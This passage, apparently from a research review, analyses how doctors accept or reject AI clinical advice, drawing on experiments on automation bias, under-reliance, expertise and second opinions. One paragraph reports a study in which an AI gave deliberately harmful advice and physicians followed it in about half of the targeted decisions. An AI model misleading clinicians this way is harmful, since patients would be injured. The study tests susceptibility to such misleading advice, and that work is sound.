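The experiments with palliative-care clinicians and GPs also leave it unclear whether an algorithm's reputation matters. Assurances about its accuracy may have swayed the palliative-care clinicians but made no detectable difference to the GPs.

It can be sensible to accept more advice from a system that is usually right, even though this means catching fewer of its errors. In the signal detection model, the best threshold for rejecting advice depends on how often the advice is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Its distance above the midpoint between the two curves, in standard deviations, is:

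ln[(share right ÷ share wrong) ÷ H] ÷ d′

H is the harm from accepting wrong advice divided by the harm from rejecting right advice. For a reader with the sensitivity of the radiologists in the X-ray study (1.3), the best threshold gives these rejection rates:

| Share of advice that is wrong | H | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 43% | 7% |
| 25% | 10 | 94% | 60% |
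| 5% | 1 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 10 | 57% | 13% |

The first row uses the share of wrong advice in the X-ray study and counts both mistakes as equally bad. A radiologist who only wanted to get as many cases right as possible should have rejected 43% of the wrong diagnoses. The radiologists rejected 50%, without knowing how many would be wrong. Given how well they could tell right advice from wrong, they therefore accepted advice about as readily as they should have for that goal.

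If only 5% of the advice were wrong, the same radiologist should reject just 6% of the wrong diagnoses, and she would appear to have severe automation bias. Whether this is acceptable depends on H, the harm of accepting a wrong diagnosis relative to rejecting a correct one. Missing a collapsed lung may be far worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. If accepting a wrong diagnosis is ten times as harmful, she should reject more than half of the wrong diagnoses. Doctors rarely know the error rate of their software, let alone H, but the calculation shows that a high rate of following wrong advice doesn't by itself prove that a doctor trusts the software too much.

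### Does expertise protect doctors?

Dratsch and colleagues divided their radiologists by experience. All three groups did about equally well when the suggested category was right, but not when it was wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

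The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. They may have been unable to tell the two apart, although some could have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. The very experienced radiologists rejected 18% of the right suggestions and corrected 46% of the wrong ones, which is still fewer than half. Experience seems to have made them better at recognising errors without making them more sceptical of advice in general.

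*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The study shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

Expertise also seemed to help in the chest X-ray experiment. Radiologists rejected 50% of the wrong diagnoses, while the internal and emergency physicians, who have less training in reading X-rays, rejected 38% and rejected more of the right ones. Radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall. But experience didn't predict who would accept both wrong diagnoses, and in the simulated ward it made little visible difference to how often physicians stopped an unsafe dose. Perhaps extreme doses are obvious to junior physicians too, in which case expertise would help mainly with subtler errors.

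*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary-care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning. Its wrong explanations misled the public, but the effect was much weaker among people with more clinical training, though it didn't disappear. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students who tried out a chatbot exercise couldn't reliably tell when the AI had helped them and when it had misled them.

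Inexperienced doctors may also gain the most from good advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared how experienced and inexperienced clinicians diagnosed autism in children, with and without a decision aid. Accuracy was 62.5% when the aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one, and the size of this gap depended on whether the clinician had completed training. The study concludes that the aid could particularly benefit inexperienced clinicians if it is highly accurate. The clinicians' confidence didn't depend on whether the aid was right, unlike that of the physicians who read chest X-rays, so they would have had less warning of an error.

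In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, which studied 225 physicians. Hudes reports that they made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the AI's advice was deliberately harmful and in 2.0% when it wasn't.

### Comparing the experiments

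| Experiment | Type of error | Participants | Share of cases with wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme doses | Intensive-care physicians | 2 of 6 | 17% not stopped |
| Gaube and colleagues | Plausible diagnoses with supporting findings | Radiologists | 2 of 8 | 50% accepted |
| Gaube and colleagues | Plausible diagnoses with supporting findings | Internal and emergency physicians | 2 of 8 | 62% accepted |
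| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS category | Inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 right | 80% misclassified |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS category | Very experienced radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 right | 55% misclassified |
| Qazi and colleagues | Subtle errors in a chatbot's advice | Physicians trained in AI | 3 of 6 | Reasoning score 14 points lower |

The share of wrong advice doesn't explain the differences in failure rate. Between a quarter and a third of the advice was wrong in each of the first three experiments, yet the failure rate ranged from 17% to 80%. The share could still matter, because none of the researchers varied it within an experiment. All four experiments also included far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate.

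The most direct evidence is that expertise affects whether doctors follow wrong advice, because two of the experiments gave the same task to doctors with different levels of expertise. Researchers can't assign experience at random, and senior doctors may differ from juniors in other ways, but the gap between very experienced and inexperienced radiologists was large. The evidence that doctors follow advice they can't easily check is weaker. It comes from differences between a few X-rays and from research summarised in reviews.

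The effects of plausibility and a good track record on doctors are inferences from comparing separate experiments. Participants in each experiment saw only one general type of error, and none of the experiments compared a system that had earned its users' trust with an otherwise identical one that hadn't.

The experiments also differed in when the doctors saw the advice. The intensive-care physicians had to choose their own doses before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists saw the advice together with the image. Doctors who have already reached a conclusion may find it easier to notice a wrong recommendation, so deciding first may explain some of the protection that seems to come from the doses being extreme.

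The form of the answer matters too. The stop rate counts an intensive-care physician as resisting the advice even if she moved her dose partway towards it. A radiologist has to choose a single BI-RADS category, so if the wrong suggestion influences her enough to change it, she gets the whole case wrong.

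## When does advice leave the decision unchanged?

In some experiments, good advice made no measurable difference to clinicians' decisions. Researchers call it under-reliance when people reject or ignore advice they should have followed. But an unchanged decision isn't necessarily under-reliance. Suppose doctors in a hospital usually give a certain type of patient 200 ml of fluid an hour, and the average stays the same after the hospital installs an AI. There are four possible explanations:

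- The AI also recommended about 200 ml, so the doctors already agreed with it.
- The AI recommended 300 ml, and the doctors considered this dose and rejected it.
- The AI recommended 300 ml, but the doctors never opened the program or didn't notice the number.
- Some doctors went up to 300 ml and others went down to 100 ml, so the average hid both changes.

Doctors who reject or miss the AI's recommendation of 300 ml are under-relying on it only if 300 ml was the better dose. If some doctors raised the dose and others lowered it in response to the AI, it had a large effect on individual patients, even if the average dose stayed the same.

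### Pharmacists who kept their own doses

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and leave an infection untreated if it is too low. For *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* (2023), Liu, Barreto and colleagues interviewed 13 hospital pharmacists who set vancomycin doses for critically ill patients. Each pharmacist proposed doses for eight cases and then saw an AI's recommendation.

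The pharmacist and the AI already agreed in 16 of the 104 case reviews. In the other 88, the pharmacists kept their own dose 69 times (78%) and were willing to change it 19 times. They had seen the AI's recommendation each time, so they rejected it deliberately in those 69 cases. Some said they didn't know why the AI had chosen its dose, and one said, "I like my dosing better." Others thought the AI didn't account for how the patient's condition was changing, or planned to start with their own dose and adjust it after a blood test.

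Pharmacists who accepted a change did so mainly because the AI's dose was close to their own, so the advice tended to change doses where the change mattered least. GPs with the cancer risk calculator, by contrast, changed their judgments more when its estimate was further from theirs.

Nine of the 13 pharmacists had said that the system could improve their dosing decisions and that they would use it. What they said about AI poorly predicted how they responded to it, as was also true of the intensive-care doctors in Nagendran's on-screen experiment, who were lukewarm about AI.

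Liu and colleagues didn't establish whether the doctors' or the AI's doses were better, so the 78% isn't a rate of under-reliance. They do cite research in which nearly two thirds of intensive-care patients missed the initial target for vancomycin levels in the blood, so dosing could be improved. But the AI's doses might have missed the target too.

Overrides of prescribing alerts are hard to interpret for the same reason. A doctor overrides an alert when she orders a drug despite a software warning, for example that it interacts with another drug. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 warnings, of which 50 concern a real danger. A doctor who overrides 900 unnecessary warnings and no important ones has the same 90% override rate as a doctor who overrides 855 unnecessary warnings and 45 important ones. The rate also doesn't show whether a doctor read the warnings or closed them by habit.

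### Radiologists who followed the AI without becoming more accurate

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised August 2026), found that seeing predictions from an AI more accurate than most radiologists didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. They read some with the AI's predictions and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without.

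Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. The AI matched this standard better than 78% of the participants did. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they had noticed the advice. But their accuracy didn't significantly improve, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI didn't use, reduced their average error by 4%.

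The AI did not change radiologists' average accuracy because its positive and negative effects cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Overall, 48% of them did better with the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who were uncertain on their own and harmed those who were confident that an abnormality was absent. This evidence is weaker because some of the pattern could arise without any advice. A radiologist who gives a healthy patient a 2% probability can hardly improve on a second reading, so random variation alone would tend to make her second estimate worse. Sorting the cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

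### Why accurate advice can fail to help

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Using logarithms of the odds, their best-fitting model was approximately:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds from own reading + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both this evidence and her own reading, but count only what the AI's prediction adds to her own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, which is far too little, and the researchers call this automation neglect. This weight isn't a share of the distance to the advice, so it can't be compared with the GPs' weight of 0.54.

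Underweighting alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, because radiologists would adjust their assessments in the right direction, but not far enough. However, in the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This second error can shift their assessments in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and estimates a 40% probability. The AI has taken account of everything she noticed and more, so the best estimate is whatever it predicts. If it predicts 30%, she should reduce her estimate to 30%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she treats it as separate evidence, it looks like a reason to raise her estimate. The model's weights give these results:

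| AI's prediction | Radiologist alone | Best estimate | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 31% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

She ends up nine points closer to the best estimate for the first patient and ten points further from it for the second. Across equal numbers of such patients, the AI would make her estimates slightly less accurate on average, even though she should have adopted its prediction every time. If she had given both sources a full weight of 1 while still treating them as independent, she would have put the second patient's probability at 72%, so her reluctance to follow the AI reduces the error caused by assuming independence.

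The real radiologists showed the same pattern. On average, they raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although an ideal reader would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this explanation mathematically. It shows that an informative AI can make a person's decisions worse if the person misjudges how much the AI's information overlaps with their own.

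The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence that average accuracy didn't improve. The researchers hadn't registered the model in advance, and they fitted it to data from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients both with and without the AI. The AI was also an academic system from 2019. A system that gave fewer uncertain predictions would probably mislead radiologists less often.

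Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources better. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's authors, and the physician Eric Topol have also argued for clearly separate roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The gain from assigning cases individually may be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used data from 159 of the radiologists to choose between the AI, the radiologist and both together for each case. Even with radiologists' time counted as free, this improved on using the best single option for every case by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

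### Advice on antidepressants

Advice can also appear to have no effect because the effects of right and wrong recommendations cancel out. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored each drug as 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one or 1 for the best. The clinicians averaged 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with advice. They would have averaged 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation.

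Two thirds of the recommendations were right. The clinicians averaged 0.384 after right advice, which wasn't significantly better than without advice, and 0.299 after wrong advice, which was significantly worse. Even if the system had been right 95% of the time, clinicians who responded in the same way would have averaged only 0.380, because they made so little use of the right advice.

They might have followed a system like that more often once they had learned to trust it. They could not build that trust during the experiment because the researchers labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model.

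### Two trials of GPT-4

Two trials of GPT-4 with American physicians seem to contradict each other. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their scores, although GPT-4 scored much higher than the physicians when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

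In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians an electrocardiogram and a video of an actor describing chest pain. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions, and after each answer they received advice from GPT-4 and could change their choice. They answered more questions correctly after the advice, whether the actor was a white man or a Black woman.

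| | 2024 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnosis of up to six varied cases | Triage, risk and treatment in one case |
| Measure | Graded written reasoning | Multiple-choice answers |
| Delivery | Physicians decided what to ask | Prepared answers to two questions, free chat for the other two |
| Comparison | Physicians without GPT-4 | The same physicians' first answers |
| Without GPT-4 | 74% | 47% (white man), 63% (Black woman) |
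| With GPT-4 | 76% | 65% (white man), 80% (Black woman) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | Not reported |

Some of the difference probably comes from how the physicians got the advice. In the 2024 trial, all 22 physicians whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so they hadn't ignored it. But a physician who asked about one blood test might never have seen the diagnosis GPT-4 would have given for the whole case. GPT-4 got its 92% when the researchers gave it the full case with a prompt they had refined.

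In the 2025 trial, much of the improvement came on the first question, which had a prepared answer. Physicians improved less on the two questions with free chat. However, only 12% of physicians had initially answered the first question correctly, so it also had the most room for improvement.

The trials also used different measures. In the 2025 trial, a physician could adopt GPT-4's answer to a multiple-choice question with one click, while the 2024 trial graded written reasoning, so adopting GPT-4's diagnosis earned only some of the points. Nobody in the 2025 trial answered twice without advice, so some of the gain may have come from having a second look. The 2024 trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, because the adjusted difference was 2 points with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

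The effect of advice may also depend on the task. Goh and colleagues cite another randomised trial in which access to a language model significantly improved physicians' decisions about managing patients. But access can also help with diagnosis. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, which ended in May 2025 and used a similar scoring system and up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points.

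The physicians in Pakistan started further behind the model than those in the American trial, but access to it also closed a larger share of the gap. Unaided physicians in Pakistan scored about 39 points below the model alone, and those with access scored 11.5 points below it, so access closed about 27.5 points of the gap. In the American trial, it closed about 2 of 16 points. Training may have helped, since all the physicians in Pakistan had learned how to use language models, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

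A study could directly test the effect of how advice is delivered by giving all physicians the same cases, showing half of them the model's full answer and letting the other half ask the model for what they want.

### Who is least likely to change their mind?

Doctors are less likely to change a decision if they trust themselves more than the AI. The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people gave AI recommendations less weight when they thought the AI was less accurate and when they were more confident in their own first judgement. That is sensible if their confidence is justified.

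Confidence isn't always a good guide to skill, however. According to Agarwal and colleagues, later analyses of their data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more.

Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily make clinicians more willing to use its advice either. In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant study, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they weren't familiar with it at all. Clinicians with more familiarity rated the recommendations as more helpful but made less accurate choices. The study relied on clinicians' own ratings of their familiarity, so some may have overestimated what they knew.

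### How under-reliance can harm patients

Rejecting good advice does harm when the advice would have corrected a mistake, but not when the doctor's own decision was equally good. Intensive-care physicians said they would stop 29% of safe recommendations, and in some of those cases their own decisions may have been equally good.

The doctor in the earlier example was right 70% of the time on her own and 80.2% of the time with the AI's advice. If she ignored the advice completely, she would make 102 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients than if she used it. She would also never have a negative consultation, so researchers who counted only negative consultations would miss the harm.

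In the first question of the chest-pain trial, the correct choice was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Before seeing GPT-4's advice, 62% of the physicians chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week. A physician who kept either plan after seeing correct advice would have delayed emergency care.

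*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested emergency physicians on chest X-rays for which the AI's output was always correct. When physicians had initially missed a pneumothorax in a subtle case, they ordered a CT scan about two thirds of the time after the AI's alert. In the remaining third, some may have accepted the diagnosis without wanting a scan, but any who dismissed the alert would have left a collapsed lung undiagnosed. The scan orders were simulated and the researchers didn't track patient outcomes, so the study can't show how much harm dismissed alerts would have caused.

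## Do second opinions limit the effect or amplify it?

Doctors who are unsure about a treatment often ask a colleague. A colleague could protect the patient from bad AI advice, but one who has seen the same advice could make a mistake more likely. In the intensive-care simulation, physicians could ask for help twice per patient, once after choosing their own doses and again after seeing the AI's. Junior physicians could ask for a senior's support, and senior physicians for a second opinion.

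Festor and colleagues report that physicians asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice. After seeing it, they asked in 57% of trials when the advice was unsafe and 36% when it was safe. Only the rise after unsafe advice was statistically significant. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for those with more experience.

Physicians in the simulation only said whether they would want help, and no senior colleague provided it. The experiment therefore shows how often doctors would ask, but it did not test whether asking has any benefit.

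### How many unsafe doses would a colleague catch?

Physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. In about seven more trials, they wouldn't have stopped the recommendation but did ask for help, and in the remaining six they did neither. The number of unsafe doses that reach a patient depends on what the colleague does in those seven trials:

| Colleague's response to the seven recommendations | Unsafe recommendations that get through | Share of all 76 |
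|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 6 | 8% |
| Misses 17%, like the physicians in the experiment | 7.2 | 9.5% |
| Endorses all of them | 13 | 17% |

The first row matches the 92% rejection rate in the paper's abstract. The second row is more realistic but may still be too optimistic. Physicians' 17% miss rate covers all the unsafe recommendations, including the obvious ones, whereas a colleague would judge only the seven that another physician had already failed to stop. If those were harder to recognise and the colleague missed half of them, 12.5% of all the unsafe recommendations would get through.

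Physicians also don't seem to have asked for help more often when they needed it most. They made about 43 requests after unsafe advice, a rate of 57%, and about 36 of those came from physicians who would have stopped the recommendation anyway. Physicians therefore asked for help in about 57% of trials when they caught the danger and 54% when they missed it. Thirteen missed recommendations are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that missing the danger made physicians more likely to ask.

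Asking for help may have made up for juniors' inexperience. Juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than seniors, but they stopped or escalated slightly more (94% compared with 91%). Neither difference was significant. Festor and colleagues suggest that some AI tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if they can get senior advice. But in the simulation, juniors could ask for help without disturbing anyone. A junior on a night shift who wanted help with seven patients in ten might have to wake someone up each time, and would probably ask less often.

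Even without AI, second opinions have limits, and they help most when the colleague knows more than the doctor who asks. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of getting further opinions on 240 skin lesions, including melanomas. Pathologists misclassified the fewest lesions when every lesion got a second opinion and all the reviewers had specialist training in skin pathology. They misclassified the most when all the reviewers were general pathologists. None of the strategies did much to reduce disagreement about the earliest melanomas.

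### Do the most influenced doctors ask for help?

Festor and colleagues also compared how far vasopressor doses moved among all the physicians with how far they moved among those who didn't ask for help. For the 84-year-old woman with a urinary infection, the unsafe recommendation of 0.75 mcg/kg/min clearly shifted doses in the group as a whole, but the shift was not apparent among those who didn't ask for help. The researchers conclude that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

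If this is right, asking for a second opinion works as a safeguard, because colleagues would check the doses that the AI had distorted most. But the advice may not have caused the requests. A physician who is unsure what to prescribe has good reason both to move towards a recommendation and to ask someone else. Physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so many were already unsure. Some may also have written down a bolder dose because they expected a senior to check it.

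Experience may also explain why the physicians who didn't ask moved less. If the junior and senior groups were the same size, seniors would account for about 70% of the trials without a request.

The experiment is too small to settle the question. Each patient had an unsafe recommendation in about 13 trials, and if 43% of those physicians didn't ask for help, the comparison depends on five or six people per patient. The physicians had rated their confidence before seeing the advice, so a larger experiment with the same design could compare physicians who were equally confident and equally senior at the start.

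It may not matter to the patient whether the AI's advice or the doctor's uncertainty led to the request for a second opinion. Either way, a colleague would check the dose, and the check would help if the colleague's judgement was sound, which depends partly on what the colleague has seen.

### When the colleague has seen the advice

Suppose a senior physician reviews every recommendation and misses 17% of the unsafe ones, as the junior does. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same unsafe recommendation 2.9% of the time (0.17 × 0.17). If the misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is:

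0.17² + r × 0.17 × 0.83

With a correlation of 0.5, the junior and senior physicians would both miss 9.9%, and with a correlation of 1, the senior would catch nothing that the junior had missed. Some correlation is unavoidable because both physicians see the same patient and had similar training. Showing both of them the AI's recommendation is likely to increase it.

A senior can also make the dose worse. In an earlier example, a junior first chose 0.10 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline for the 84-year-old woman, saw the unsafe recommendation of 0.75 and raised her dose to 0.23. Suppose that the senior would also have chosen 0.10 on her own, and that she takes a plain average of all the doses she hears about, including hers:

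| What the senior hears | Agreed dose (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|
| The junior's first dose (0.10) | 0.10 |
| The junior's revised dose (0.23) | 0.17 |
| The junior's revised dose (0.23) and the AI's dose (0.75) | 0.36 |

In the last row, the second opinion has amplified the AI's influence, because the patient gets over 50% more than the junior would have given without help. The senior thinks she is weighing three opinions equally, but the junior has already moved a fifth of the way toward the AI's dose, so that dose has a weight of 0.4 in the result instead of a third. A real senior might well see that 0.75 was dangerous and disregard it. She would find the mistake much harder to notice in the second row, where she sees only a moderately high dose from a colleague and may not know that an AI was involved.

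*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some idea of how well people check an AI's output, though the tasks weren't clinical. On questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were no less accurate than people who worked without it, so many would probably have failed those questions anyway, but their agreement with the AI was still poor evidence that it was right.

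### The nurse who disagreed

Colleagues can also influence a doctor who hasn't asked for their opinion. In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the researcher playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI's recommendation. The physician's decision stayed the same in 95% of these 38 trials. In the other two, junior physicians who had intended to stop the recommendation agreed to let it go ahead.

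With so few trials, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The nurse could talk a physician out of stopping a recommendation only if the physician had meant to stop it, so two changes matter more than they might seem to. If physicians had missed 17% of the unsafe recommendations in these trials before the nurse spoke, the two changes would have raised that share to about 22%.

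No comparison group answered the question again without pressure from the nurse, so the two juniors might have changed their minds anyway. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the points the nurse raised, including the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position, could have prevented the changes, but they didn't test this. A consultant who supported the AI's dose might be harder for a junior to resist than a nurse, but the experiment didn't test that either.

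### Asking a colleague after disagreeing with the AI

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output keeps that judgement independent, but it may also affect whether a doctor asks for help. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, they decided which of 33 possible findings were present and whether they would want a colleague's opinion on each finding. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

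The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The difference looks small partly because most findings were absent and both the radiologists and the AI marked them as absent. When the AI flagged a finding as present, those who saw its output from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

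The AI's flags give better evidence of anchoring than these averages do. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and the software flagged findings that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. A finding that scores 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at 60% must come mainly from the flag. Fogliato and colleagues estimate a jump of 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 11 points among those who gave their own answers before seeing it. Most of the effect came from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health.

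Answering before they saw the AI's output protected radiologists from some of its errors, but also made them less open to its advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the output, or about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the output from the start and 90% for those who answered first, compared with 94% for the AI alone.

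The radiologists wanted a second opinion on only about 1% of findings, but the two groups asked in different situations:

| Situation | AI output from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sees a finding, AI doesn't flag it | 11% | 6% |
| The same, critical findings only | 22% | 9% |
| AI flags a finding, radiologist doesn't see it | 2% | 1% |
| Both say the finding is present | 1% | 3% |

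Fogliato and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the radiologists who saw the output from the start took it more seriously, so disagreeing with it made them doubt themselves. Those who had already committed to an answer may have felt less need to ask for a second opinion. But the evidence is thin. The standard errors for the critical findings are 7 and 6 points, so a gap of 13 points could be due to chance. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, and more experienced radiologists asked less often.

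The last row of the table is the most worrying if the pattern is real. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start rarely asked for help when they agreed with a flag, although only 52% of the flags were correct according to most of the experts who had labelled the images. If a false flag persuades a radiologist, she agrees with the AI and has no obvious reason to call a colleague. A hospital that asks for second opinions only when doctor and AI disagree would miss these errors.

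An AI can also take the colleague's place. One of the veterinary radiologists said the tool could help with a doubtful finding "instead of asking a colleague their opinion". In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting melanoma, a few very experienced clinicians described using AI this way when they were still unsure after their own assessment. They disagreed about whether it was like asking an expert, a peer or someone less skilled. An AI can be useful in this role. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, clinicians who used one as a second opinion scored 82% on diagnostic cases, compared with 75% for those with only conventional resources. But if the AI replaces a colleague, only the clinician using it is left to catch its errors.

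### A second opinion next to the AI's

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) directly tested how a second opinion changes people's response to AI advice, though with online workers and film reviews instead of doctors and patients. In the first of three experiments, 428 people judged whether each of 20 reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdicts of an AI that judged 15 of the reviews correctly. Some also saw the verdicts of another worker who had judged the reviews without the AI. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

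Second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the opinions came from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance (following the AI when it was wrong) fell by 12.0 percentage points, and under-reliance (not following it when it was right) rose by 6.1 points. Accuracy didn't change significantly. People took longer to decide when they saw opinions from workers who often disagreed with the AI.

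Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share a of cases, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − a) × 12.0 − a × 6.1

This gives a net loss of 1.6 points in accuracy when the AI is right 75% of the time, as it was in the experiment. The gain and loss balance when the AI is right about two thirds of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, second opinions would lower accuracy by 5.2 points. The calculation assumes that the colleague is no better an adviser than the workers in the experiment. The workers who agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews can't have been right about more than 55% of them, so they were much worse advisers than a consultant would be.

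Lu and colleagues found no sign that agreement from a second person amplifies trust in a wrong AI. People who saw a second worker agree with a wrong verdict were somewhat less likely to follow it than people who saw only the AI's verdict. Perhaps they became more sceptical of the AI in general because they saw a second opinion on every review, and many of those opinions disagreed with it. The second workers had also formed their opinions without seeing the AI's verdict, unlike many colleagues on a ward.

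In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers labeled the same second opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI. The label made no significant difference to how people used them. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's verdict. Humans had written all the second opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a real second AI would work. Two AI systems trained on similar data might make many of the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

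The third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could request a second opinion when they wanted one. Just over a third of the people in those two groups ever did. They asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (51% compared with 47% in one group, and 43% compared with 37% in the other). Like the intensive-care physicians, they weren't very good at asking when they most needed help.

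Among everyone who could ask for a second opinion, under-reliance still rose and over-reliance didn't fall significantly. The researchers then looked at the 31 people who had asked at least once for the opinion of a worker who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them with similar people who couldn't ask. Those who asked followed the AI in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 61% for their matches, and under-reliance didn't rise significantly. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the matching used age, education and similar characteristics, and people who choose to ask for help may differ in other ways, such as being more careful.

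### Second readers of mammograms

Many breast-screening programmes build in a second opinion by having two people read every mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, examined what happens when the second reader can see the first one's marks. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read the mammograms first, and four other radiologists then accepted, removed or added marks. The 220 women had 95 cancers between them, a far higher rate than in normal screening.

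Over 1,760 readings of single breasts, the second readers corrected many more errors than they introduced:

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 943 (94%) |
| Correctly marked a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |

However, the second readers tended to miss the same cancers as the first. The second readers missed 45 of the 368 readings with cancer, or 12%. If their misses had been unrelated to the first reader's, both would have missed about six, but both missed 32, a correlation of about 0.6. Some of this overlap arises because certain cancers are hard for anyone to see, and some may arise because second readers looked less closely where there was no mark. Nobody read the same images without the first reader's marks, so the study can't separate the two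 causes.

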